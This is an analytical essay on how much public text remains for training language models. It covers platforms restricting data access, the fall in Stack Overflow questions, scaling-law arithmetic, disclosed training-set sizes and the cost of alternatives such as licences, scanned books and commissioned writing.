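Until 2023, Twitter let verified university researchers download 10 million posts a month for free through its API, the interface that lets programs request data, according to *Twitter API Pricing*, a guide by the software vendor Zernio. Large customers could buy a stream of all public posts or of a tenth of them. Twitter, now called X, ended the free research access that year and began charging for most other uses. At the end of June it also began requiring a login to read posts in a browser. It soon let visitors open single posts without logging in again, but this does little to help a crawler copy the whole site.

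For most of the time since then, developers without an enterprise contract had to choose between flat-rate plans. Duong (2026) reports in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* that these cost $200 and $5,000 before the company switched to charging per use. X now charges half a cent for each post that a program reads and caps this plan at 3 million posts a month, which would cost $15,000. If users write 375 million posts a day, as Educating Silicon assumes, the monthly cap is less than 1 percent of one day's posts. At that rate of posting, ten years of posts would cost about $6.8 billion at the listed price, if X were willing to sell them that way.

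Reddit's text was easier to get in bulk because Pushshift, the archive that Baumgartner and colleagues described, offered files of nearly every public post and comment. In 2023 Reddit and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced that AI developers would have to pay for text they had previously taken for free, according to *Data Does Not Want to Be Free*. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access that spring and later restored it only for moderators. In 2024 it changed its robots.txt to refuse crawlers that had no agreement with it, and in 2025 it limited the Internet Archive to archiving Reddit's home page. People can still read most of Reddit without an account, so these measures mainly affect bulk collection.

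Reddit has licensed its data to OpenAI and Google and sued companies that it accuses of taking the data without a licence, as Bloomberg's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* reports. It sued Anthropic in June 2025. In October it sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, according to Engadget's *Reddit sues Perplexity and three other companies*. Reddit alleges that they collected its users' posts from Google's search results. If so, a platform that wants search traffic can't easily keep its text from other companies, because the search engine displays part of it.

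The October suit relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that forbids getting around technical protections on copyrighted work. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss Reddit's claims under that law against Perplexity and SerpApi, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). The judge has not decided whether the defendants broke the law. Search Engine World's *Reddit's DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google's Earlier Loss* notes that Reddit's users generally keep the copyright in what they write, which is an unresolved difficulty for the case. If Reddit wins anyway, platforms will have a way to control text they don't own.

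Stack Overflow's case is different because its users publish under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and share their posts. The company had released complete copies of its network's posts since 2009, and in 2014 it moved them to the Internet Archive (*Stack Exchange Creative Commons data now hosted by the Internet Archive*, 2014). In July 2024 it put new copies behind a login. Users must now accept a statement, quoted in Archive Team's *Stack Exchange*, that the file is for projects that don't include training a large language model. Under the stated terms, users who pass it on for that purpose may lose access to future downloads.

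Volunteers still repost the files. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) is a 91.6-gigabyte copy on the Internet Archive with posts up to the end of 2025, so a developer that ignores the company's wishes can still get nearly everything. Licensed developers get newer material, but only while they keep paying. Stack Overflow describes its licences as subscriptions in *Ongoing community data protection* (2024) and says that a partner whose access ends must retrain its models without the data.

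| Platform | What outsiders could download before | What changed | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (X) | 10 million posts a month, free for verified researchers | Paid API and login requirement, 2023 | Up to 3 million posts a month at half a cent each, more by contract |
| Reddit | Archives of nearly all public posts and comments | Charges and the end of Pushshift's open archive, 2023 | Licences for companies, lawsuits against scrapers |
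| Stack Overflow | Complete copies of all posts | Login and terms against training, 2024 | Official copies behind a login, volunteers' copies without one |

As with closed news sites, developers that copied these platforms earlier still have the old text. Neither they nor newcomers have free official access to what people have posted on X or Reddit since then.

### From mailing lists to private groups

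The oldest online discussions were the easiest to copy. Usenet servers passed messages to one another, so every institution that ran one held a full copy of the groups it carried. Anyone could subscribe to a public mailing list and keep the messages. Web forums kept all their posts on one site, but most let visitors and crawlers read them without joining.

Many hobby and local discussions moved from forums to Facebook groups, which require an account and often an administrator's approval. People join Discord servers and Slack workspaces by invitation or with an account, and search engines don't list the messages. Telegram has both private groups and public channels that anyone can read on the web. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them.

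According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, programmers began joining Discord and Telegram groups around 2020, partly because these were friendlier places to ask questions than Stack Overflow. Nobody outside a Discord server can later find an answer posted there.

People send far more private messages than the old public archives hold. If Meta's apps carry 100 billion messages a day, they carry about as many in two minutes as the mailing-list archive Gmane had collected by 2013 (130 million), and about as many in six minutes as the largest Usenet dataset contains (408 million). By the estimates of Villalobos and colleagues, more than four-fifths of all text online is out of search engines' reach.

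Those figures can't show how much public conversation moved, because most private messages are between friends and relatives who would never have written them on a forum. The accessible pool lost only the posts people would have written in public if the closed apps didn't exist, and nobody can count those directly. Outsiders can see the move only as a fall in new posts on the sites people left. Stack Overflow's fall is the best documented, although many of its users left for AI chatbots instead of private groups.

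### The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow received 207,169 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In September 2026 it received 969. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports these figures from the site's public database.

Counts for single months are unreliable because they change with the date of the query. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 1,076 questions for June and 1,442 for July, and treats the rise as a possible sign that the decline had stopped. Cornelißen's later query shows a fall instead, from 1,705 in June to 1,175 in July. Deleted questions disappear from the database, which could explain the lower figure for July but not the higher one for June. Deletion also lowers the counts for older months, so the true decline is probably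 steeper than the counts show.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites that it should have affected less. Two were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese site called Segmentfault, since ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China. The others were forums for university-level and research mathematics, at which ChatGPT was still poor. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow, which removes the effect of holidays and anything else that hits all the sites at once.

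They fitted the model to the logarithm of weekly posts, counting both questions and answers, from January 2022 to May 2023. The estimated effect was −0.163, an average fall of 15 percent (1 − e^(−0.163)) over the first six months. The fall grew as more people adopted ChatGPT and levelled off at about 25 percent by the end of April 2023. For questions alone, the average fall was 10 percent, and the evidence for it was weaker.

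They call the 25 percent a lower bound, because some users of the comparison sites must have switched to ChatGPT too. They could not extend the analysis beyond 2023, because models soon became available in Russia and China and improved at mathematics, which left no comparison site unaffected by AI.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, predicted how many people would have visited Stack Overflow without ChatGPT by combining the traffic of other popular websites in proportions that had matched Stack Overflow's traffic before the release. Actual visits were about 12 percent below the prediction, or 1 million people a day. The number of questions on 50 popular topics also fell markedly compared with the same months a year earlier, but they found no such fall in Reddit communities on the same topics. They suggest that this is because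 people also go to Reddit for company, which chatbots provide less well than answers.

The two studies reached different conclusions about who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the people still asking questions had older accounts, which suggests that newcomers left first. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell by only 8 percent, while posts by people who had posted 1 to 100 times before fell by more than 20 percent. Part of the difference may be that Burtch and colleagues looked at the people asking questions, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also counted answers, which experienced users cut back on most.

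### What else could explain the fall

The decline began long before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) dates it to 2014, when moderators became faster at closing questions and removing those they considered poor. PPC Land cites research in which 49 percent of 968 posts from new users met obstacles such as closure, no reply or unexplained downvotes. After a rise during the first pandemic lockdowns, the decline sped up in June 2020, around the time programmers were moving to Discord and Telegram.

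A decline that began before ChatGPT's release can be mistaken for an effect of AI. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested for this by repeating its analysis with false release dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and found apparent effects as large as the published ones. One group of Reddit communities seemed to have lost questions to AI, but it had already been shrinking by about 18 percent a year relative to the comparison communities. The study's main estimate for Reddit was a 5.1 percent increase in posts, and it ruled out a fall of more than 3.4 percent.

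This is a good reason to doubt estimates of 10 or 15 percent over a few months, but it matters much less for the later collapse of Stack Overflow. Using the yearly totals that PPC Land reports, questions fell by about 8 percent a year between 2016 and 2022, from 2.18 million to 1.34 million. If that rate had continued, users would have asked about 1.05 million questions in 2025. Extending the steeper fall of 2020 to 2022, 15 percent a year, gives about 820,000. The actual number was 108,981, which is 90 percent below the first projection and 87 percent below the second.

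Some of that gap may come from Stack Overflow's ban on AI-written posts. The site imposed it within a week of ChatGPT's release, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the ban's effect from the chatbot's. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) describes earlier research that found fewer questions and answers after such bans. One explanation is that people stop asking when they expect fewer answers, which would also amplify any initial loss of users. Moderation and private groups surely contributed, but the timing and size of the collapse make AI assistants the most likely main cause.

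### Which questions disappeared

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions, mostly about the programming language Python, by difficulty. Basic questions fell from an average of 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT's release to about 7 percent three years after it, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent. Popular topics, on which models had the most training text, also lost share to rare ones.

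Han and colleagues conclude that complex and less common knowledge persists. This holds for its share of questions, but not for the number asked. If the same percentages applied to the whole site, advanced questions fell 86 percent, from about 16,400 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, while basic questions fell 99 percent. Stack Overflow makes a similar argument in a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), saying that developers now report asking more advanced questions. That may be true of the questions they still post on the site, but they post far fewer advanced questions there than before.

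The number of tokens lost is tiny. Stack Overflow received 1.2 million fewer questions in 2025 than in 2022. Even if each question and its answers came to 1,000 tokens, the loss would be 1.2 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of 1 percent of the indexed web. But much of the missing text would have been about new software, for which no older discussion exists. Cornelißen considers it an open question whether models can learn the same things from documentation and code alone.

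Stack Overflow has also launched a test version of a site where AI agents share what they know and check solutions. The site could produce useful records of what works, but they would be largely machine-written.

### Chinese text inside apps

China's online conversation takes place mostly in apps, which leaves little Chinese text on the public web. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that the survey company W3Techs finds Chinese on 1.3 percent of the web, compared with nearly half for English, 6 percent for Spanish and 5 percent for Japanese. Yet China has more than a billion internet users, over a sixth of the world's total. Much of what they write is inside WeChat, a messaging app with many other functions, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, neither of which shares its data with outside developers.

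If 1.3 percent of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens were Chinese, that would be 6.6 trillion tokens before any filtering. Educating Silicon's estimate for Weibo alone is 38 trillion, nearly six times as much. The comparison is rough because W3Techs counts a small shop's website the same as a news archive, and the estimate of the indexed web comes from Google, which may cover Chinese pages poorly. Both problems could make the public stock look too small, but they would have to be large to reverse the conclusion that most Chinese text is on platforms.

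In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving vehicles and robots. These datasets could help a model run a factory or read a medical record, but they would do little to replace everyday conversation. Chinese publishers have meanwhile begun to forbid AI training on their work, so the public supply of training data may shrink while the state builds its own datasets.

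The shortage is also uneven among Chinese developers. Tencent, which owns WeChat, and ByteDance, which owns Douyin, both develop language models.

### What the owners can still use

A company that closes its platform to outsiders still has every post on its servers and may be able to train on them or sell access. Several social media firms told Nature in 2024 that they use their own material for training. Villalobos estimated for the same article that such proprietary text might add another quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion) to the supply. Much of it is low-quality or repeated, and he calculated that it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half even if a single developer could use all of it, which none can because rival companies own the platforms.

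The main objection is privacy. Someone who writes to a friend or a support group has chosen a small audience, and a model trained on the message may memorise details and repeat them to strangers. Consent is also harder to obtain than for a public post. One member of a group chat might agree to training, but the chat also contains everyone else's messages.

Companies have different policies on training models with their users' content. Meta said in 2025 that it trains on public posts and comments by adults, but not on people's private messages to friends and family. X lets users opt out of having their posts used to train Grok, the model from its sister company xAI. According to a 2024 article in Nature, the video-call company Zoom said in its terms that it would not train on customers' content, while the transcription service Otter said it did train on recordings and transcripts after removing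 identifying details.

Encryption restricts what a platform's owner can train on more firmly than policy does. Meta runs WhatsApp but can't read users' messages in transit, so it can't simply copy them into a training set. An encrypted platform's size in tokens therefore overstates how much text even its owner could train on. Messaging apps account for a large part of the estimated text that search engines don't index.

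Programmers now mostly ask AI companies' chatbots the questions they once posted on Stack Overflow. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that this gives the companies with the most users an advantage, because they can learn from conversations that competitors never see. If a user comes back with another error message, the chat also shows that the first answer didn't work. On Stack Overflow, anyone could have read that exchange and trained a model on it.

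## Comparing the remaining text with what frontier models use

A developer that filters the indexed web, leaves out the sites that refuse AI crawlers and trains several times on the rest has the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of new text:

510 trillion × 0.2 × 0.94 × 3.2 ≈ 300 trillion tokens

| Step | Middle value | Range | Running total | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed web | 510 trillion tokens | 130 to 2,100 trillion | 510 trillion | Google's index is a fair measure of the public web |
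| Usable share | 20% | 10 to 40% | 102 trillion | Filters tested mostly on English suit every language |
| Share not refused | 94% | 93 to 95% | 96 trillion | The whole web refuses as often as the sites in three older datasets |
| Repetition | 3.2 times | 2 to 5 times | 307 trillion | Results from small models hold for the largest ones |

If the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, the 95 percent interval for the result is about 60 to 1,500 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues, who don't subtract refusals, give a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

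The refusal rate has by far the narrowest range, but the range covers only the differences between C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, not the risk that these older, mostly English datasets differ from the rest of the web. Longpre and colleagues measured the rate on already filtered text, so it makes sense to apply it to the usable share of the web rather than to the raw web. If the true rate were twice as high, 12 percent, the estimate would fall only to about 290 trillion tokens.

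A developer that also obeyed terms of service would lose about half of the text, leaving roughly 160 trillion tokens. A developer that kept copies made before the refusals would lose much less than 6 percent.

The usable share of the text is a bigger concern. Scaling up from the text that developers have extracted from Common Crawl gave an effective stock of 80 to 140 trillion tokens, or 75 to 130 trillion after subtracting refusals. The comparisons below use both this lower estimate and the estimate of 300 trillion.

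### Small in tokens, larger in content

Refusals covering 5 to 7 percent of tokens would remove 26 to 36 trillion from an indexed web of 510 trillion. That total is uncertain, and the top of its interval is 16 times the bottom. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, losing 6 percent of the text would make them match the stock less than a month sooner. They would match it more than three years later if the stock were at the top of the interval instead of the bottom.

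But the largest domains lost 20 to 33 percent of their tokens, and in a token count, a page of court reporting counts the same as an equally long page of shoe listings. Longpre and colleagues found that news sites, encyclopedias and social media dominate the largest domains, while the millions of smaller ones are mostly blogs, shops and the websites of organisations. They expect crawls that respect robots.txt to shift towards shops and organisations. Fan and colleagues found that small models did about as well when trained without the sites that refuse crawlers, but those models had more text available than they needed.

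Developers can also repeat good sources to give them extra weight, which increases the loss. The largest domains seem to hold about 6.5 percent of C4's tokens. If a developer trains on those domains four times and on everything else once, they make up 22 percent of the training text. With refusals at 28 percent in the largest domains and 3.4 percent elsewhere, the developer loses almost 9 percent of its planned training text, compared with 5 percent without the repetition. The fourfold weight is illustrative, but some weighting of this kind is common.

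### How much text a training run needs

The amount of text a developer wants depends mainly on its computing power. Researchers measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For N parameters and D tokens, the total is therefore

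C = 6 × N × D

With C fixed, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In the scaling law, one part of the loss, A/Nᵅ, shrinks as the model grows, and another, B/Dᵝ, shrinks as the dataset grows. The total is lowest when shifting a little computing power from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when

α × A/Nᵅ = β × B/Dᵝ

The exponents α and β are similar, so the best model size and the best dataset size grow roughly in step. Villalobos and colleagues take the ratio between them from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who found that the best use of a given amount of computing power was about 20 tokens per parameter. Replacing N with D/20 gives C = 6D²/20, and so

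D = √(20C/6)

DeepMind trained Chinchilla to demonstrate the rule, using 5.8 × 10²³ operations. For that much computation, the formula gives 1.39 trillion tokens, and DeepMind used 1.4 trillion.

For 5 × 10²⁸ operations, the level at which Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to run out of public text, the formula gives

√(20 × 5 × 10²⁸ ÷ 6) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or 410 trillion tokens

This matches the stock of about 400 trillion that they project for 2028. The model would have around 20 trillion parameters.

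### Overtraining

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given training budget, but it leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model needs less compute to run. A company that expects heavy use may therefore train a smaller model on more text, even if the result is somewhat worse than the best model the same training budget could produce. Researchers call this overtraining, although the model still improves with the extra text.

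According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of July 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The table shows three ways to use that much computing power, assuming it all goes into pretraining.

| Tokens per parameter | Overtraining | Parameters | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 2 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 100 | 5 times | 0.9 trillion | 91 trillion |
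| 2,000 | 100 times | 0.2 trillion | 410 trillion |

Training on five times as many tokens per parameter multiplies the amount of text by √5, or about 2.2, because the model shrinks by the same factor. At the old growth rate, training sets take about eleven months to grow that much, so fivefold overtraining should bring the date forward by almost a year. Hundredfold overtraining needs ten times the text and should bring the date forward by 2.6 years. Villalobos and colleagues moved their date from 2028 to 2027 for fivefold overtraining and to 2025 for hundredfold.

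They chose five times as a reasonable guess, using a simple model of a company that divides its computing power between training a model and selling its output. Demand rises with the model's quality and falls with its price. If a 1 percent price cut raises demand by 1.1 percent, the most profitable ratio is close to 20 tokens per parameter. If the same cut raises demand by 2 percent, the company should overtrain by about five times. Under other plausible settings, it should overtrain by a hundred times. The calculation leaves out the cost of obtaining text, so it probably exaggerates how much developers would overtrain once text became scarce.

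Meta had already trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, well above the compute-optimal rule of 20. Villalobos and colleagues still based their main forecast on that rule because the forecast concerns the largest models, and developers usually overtrain their smaller models most.

### The forecast for 2028

Villalobos and colleagues projected the size of the largest training set in two ways and gave the projections equal weight. The first extends the past trend from a starting point of 10 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the largest datasets when they wrote. In a sample of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, dataset size grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 3.0. The second converts a forecast of the computing power behind the largest training run to tokens, using the formula above. This projection stays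 close to the past trend until about 2030, then slows as electricity, chip production and money limit the size of training runs.

The projected dataset matches the projected stock in a median year of 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. As a check on the median, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens in the middle of 2024, growing 2.4-fold a year, would reach 400 trillion in 4.2 years, which is the second half of 2028.

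The same arithmetic explains why large revisions to the estimated stock have moved the date so little. The 2024 estimate of 300 trillion tokens is thirty times the 2022 estimate of 10 trillion, but at this growth rate the increase delays the date by only 3.9 years.

Adding text from closed platforms would not delay the date for long either. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. If the indexed web also holds a quadrillion, which is towards the upper end of its range, adding the other two triples the stock. Training sets that grow 2.4-fold a year triple in 15 months, which is close to the published estimate of the delay, about a year and a half. With the central estimate of 510 trillion for the indexed web, the whole internet's 3,100 trillion would be six times as much, enough to delay the date by two years.

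A developer that has used all the available text can still make models larger by adding parameters, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. With the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, they calculated that this could bring gains equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training, but would take 100 to 1,000 times the computing power. They expect undertraining to keep progress going, at a slowing rate, for another three to six years before it plateaus.

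### Training sets since the forecast

The forecast is now two and a half years old, and many developers of open models have published the sizes of their training sets. The table compares these sizes with a trend of 2.4-fold growth from Llama 3. Most of the sizes up to August 2025 come from Epoch AI's database, and Kimi K2's comes from its developer's report, *Kimi K2* (2025). The later ones come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026), the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

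| Model | Date of release or report | Training tokens | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 18 trillion | 22 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 trillion | 35 trillion |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 37 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 44 trillion |
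| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion | 47 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 110 trillion |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 8 trillion | 110 trillion |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | November 2026 | 18 trillion | 140 trillion |

The forecast was very accurate until April 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen3 used 2.4 times as much text as Llama 3 had used a year earlier. No model in the table has used more since. The trend implies about 150 trillion tokens by December 2026, four times the largest disclosed size. Starting from the researchers' own baseline of 10 trillion in mid-2024, it implies about 90 trillion, still two and a half times the largest disclosed size.

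Since Llama 3, the largest disclosed training set has grown by about 40 percent a year. Epoch AI's database shows a faster historical trend than the paper does, with growth of 3.7-fold a year since 2010. Measured against that trend, the shortfall is far larger.

DeepSeek is one of the few developers to have published dataset sizes for successive flagship models. Its training set grew 2.2-fold between V3, at the end of 2024, and V4-Pro, in 2026, which is also slower than 2.4-fold a year. The smaller models in the table are weaker evidence because their developers may not have tried to match the largest datasets. A.X K2's developers, for example, scheduled about 8 trillion tokens for the first stage of pretraining but stopped at 6.4 trillion.

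The counts aren't strictly comparable. Motif 3's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, and its developers estimate that other tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens instead of 12.5 trillion. Llama 4's figure includes images and video. Many recent datasets also contain code and synthetic text, so a training set of 36 trillion tokens contains less human writing from the web than its size suggests.

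Training totals can also count the same text more than once. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by training the base version of K2 on 15 trillion tokens of text and other media. If those were in addition to the 15.5 trillion tokens originally used to train K2, the model has processed about 30 trillion, but nobody outside the company knows how many were distinct.

The largest disclosed training set is about an eighth of the central estimate of the effective stock, and between a quarter and a half of the lower estimate. The next table shows how long each stock would last from the end of 2026, assuming the largest training set now has 36 trillion tokens and the stocks stay the same size.

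| Effective stock | Growth of 2.4-fold a year | Growth of 40 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 trillion tokens | 2.4 years | 6 years |
| 130 trillion tokens | 1.5 years | 4 years |
| 75 trillion tokens | 10 months | 2 years |

If the central estimate of the stock is right, training sets would reach the size of the stock in 2029 at the old growth rate, or around 2033 at the slower rate, which is just outside the published interval. The disclosed training sets therefore suggest a date later than 2028, unless the lower estimate of the stock is right.

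### Are the new models overtrained?

Most of these recent models use mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token. It was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or 21 per parameter, which is almost exactly the compute-optimal ratio. Counting only active parameters, the ratio is 670, which would be overtraining by a factor of 34.

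Hoffmann and colleagues derived their ratio from dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so neither the total nor the active parameter count is a fair test of it. But the active parameters determine how much computation training takes, and these models use a lot of text for that amount of computation. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ operations (6 × 49 billion active parameters × 33 trillion tokens). The compute-optimal formula gives 5.7 trillion tokens for that much computation, about a sixth of what DeepSeek used.

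AliceAI-Foundation-80B is more extreme. It has 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, and its developers used 17.5 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining alone, or about 5,800 per active parameter.

Mixture-of-experts models have thus raised the demand for text relative to computing power, an effect Villalobos and colleagues expected from overtraining. The disclosed training sets have still stayed small because the developers that publish their sizes have used far less computing power than the largest training runs required. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, took about a fiftieth of the operations estimated for Grok 4.

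### What the undisclosed training sets could hold

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of the training sets for their main models, so outsiders have to infer them from computing power. Villalobos and colleagues put the computing power for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra at around 5 × 10²⁵ operations and calculated a dataset of about 13 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's database now lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and 4.9 trillion tokens. OpenAI may have trained on the same text more than once, which could explain part of the gap.

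Models with published sizes show how far such inferences can be off.

| Model | Design | Tokens by the formula | Tokens reported | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Dense | 11 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Mixture of experts | 5.7 trillion | 33 trillion | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Mixture of experts | 4 trillion | 36 trillion | 9 |

The estimate of 41 trillion tokens for Grok 4 could be too low for the same reason. If xAI exceeded the formula by as much as DeepSeek did, the model would have trained on about 240 trillion tokens, which is most of the central estimate of the effective stock. That seems unlikely, because a company with so much computing power can train a larger model instead. The estimate could also be too high, since some of the operations may have gone into later stages of training that use little web text.

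One entry in Epoch AI's database would return dataset sizes to their earlier trend, but it is probably another inference. It lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Dividing the 4.9 × 10²⁴ training operations in the same row by six times the model's roughly 5 billion active parameters also gives about 150 trillion, so the token count appears to come from an estimate of training compute and not from OpenAI. Even if the count is right, it could include many passes over a much smaller dataset.

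Some developers of open models have also become less forthcoming. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the company's *Kimi K3* (2026). *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes that the company had not disclosed the training data at launch. If Kimi K3 was trained on 15 to 21 tokens per parameter, like Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the total would be 43 to 58 trillion tokens. That would be a record among open models, but only about half of what the trend implied for that month.

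Growth in computing power does not suggest that the forecast date is too early. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Under the compute-optimal rule, training text would then grow 2.2-fold a year, close to the historical rate of 2.4-fold. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with a hundredth of the 5 × 10²⁸ operations in the forecast. At fivefold annual growth, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years, so models would again reach the forecast level in 2028.

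Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run a year after its release, so either growth has slowed or the larger runs since then are secret. If growth continued at the same pace, the largest run by December 2026 would take nearly 5 × 10²⁷ operations, and compute-optimal training would require about 130 trillion tokens. If the effective stock is 300 trillion tokens, such a run would leave more than half of the supply unused. If the stock is only 75 to 130 trillion, the run would use the equivalent of all the public text worth training on.

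## What developers do when public text runs short, and whether progress has slowed

A developer that has used all the public text worth training on can pay for human writing that isn't freely available, generate more text with a model, or train on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers already do all three, so a shortage of public text would not stop progress on a particular date. These substitutes differ greatly in price and in how much they add to what a model has already learned.

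### Licences

A licence gives a developer text that it could not otherwise download or use without risking a lawsuit. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) lists The Atlantic, Reuters, Wiley, Vox Media and Reddit among the companies that have sold licences. Most contracts are secret, but the press has reported a few prices. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit $60 million a year. Reddit held an estimated 384 billion tokens at the end of 2023, so if the deal covers all of them, the price is about $160 million a year per trillion tokens.

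Books cost far more. In late 2024 HarperCollins asked some of its nonfiction authors to agree to three-year AI licences at $5,000 a book, with half going to the author. At 120,000 tokens per book, that is about 4 cents per token, or $42 billion per trillion tokens.

Even large licences add little to the amount of training text. All of Reddit's text is less than 3 percent the size of Llama 3's training set. Licences are more useful for obtaining high-quality text and new text.

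### Buying and scanning books

Developers can also buy printed books and scan them. Anthropic bought millions, many second-hand, and had contractors cut off the bindings, scan the pages and throw the paper away. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that both the scanning and the training on the books were fair use, an exception in American copyright law. He did not excuse Anthropic for keeping more than 7 million copies downloaded from pirate libraries. The company settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

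The settlement covers past conduct and doesn't license future training, so $3,000 is the cost of piracy, not the price of a book's text. If buying and scanning a used book costs $20 (an assumption for illustration), a trillion tokens of book text would cost about $170 million, close to what Reddit's posts cost per year.

Books are a limited source, however. All 180 million distinct titles would yield about 21 trillion tokens, and many rare ones are never for sale. Adding them all to the roughly 102 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web would increase the total by a fifth. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, they would reach the size of this larger stock less than three months after reaching that of the web alone.

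### Commissioned writing

Developers also pay people, increasingly experts such as doctors, lawyers and programmers, to write new material. In *A Stargate for Data*, DePue estimates that spending on outside data suppliers is roughly $7 billion a year. He mentions a rumour that one supplier, Mercor, has $2 billion in revenue.

Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training sets of 64 models from scratch. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. Both assumptions deliberately keep the estimate low. By the same method, writing the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560, while its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce.

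Even so, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model in every case, including 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. At these rates, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would cost about $26 billion.

Expert writing is slower and better paid. At $50 an hour and 10 words a minute, $7 billion buys 84 billion words, or 105 billion tokens, which is about the size of the largest Usenet dataset.

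| Source | Price | Cost per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit licence | $60 million a year | $160 million a year |
| Used books, bought and scanned | $20 a book (assumed) | $170 million |
| Writers at the median minimum wage | $3.85 an hour, 30 words a minute | $1.7 billion |
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 a book for three years | $42 billion |
| Expert writers | $50 an hour, 10 words a minute (assumed) | $67 billion |

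No developer could replace the public web at the prices in the last two rows. Commissioned data is worth buying only when a small amount changes what a model can do, as when an accountant documents a procedure that nobody has published.

### Rewriting web pages

A much cheaper option is to have a model rewrite text the developer already has. In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters to paraphrase pages from C4, some in the style of Wikipedia and others as questions and answers. Models trained on both the originals and the paraphrases reached a given level of performance about three times as fast as models trained on the originals alone.

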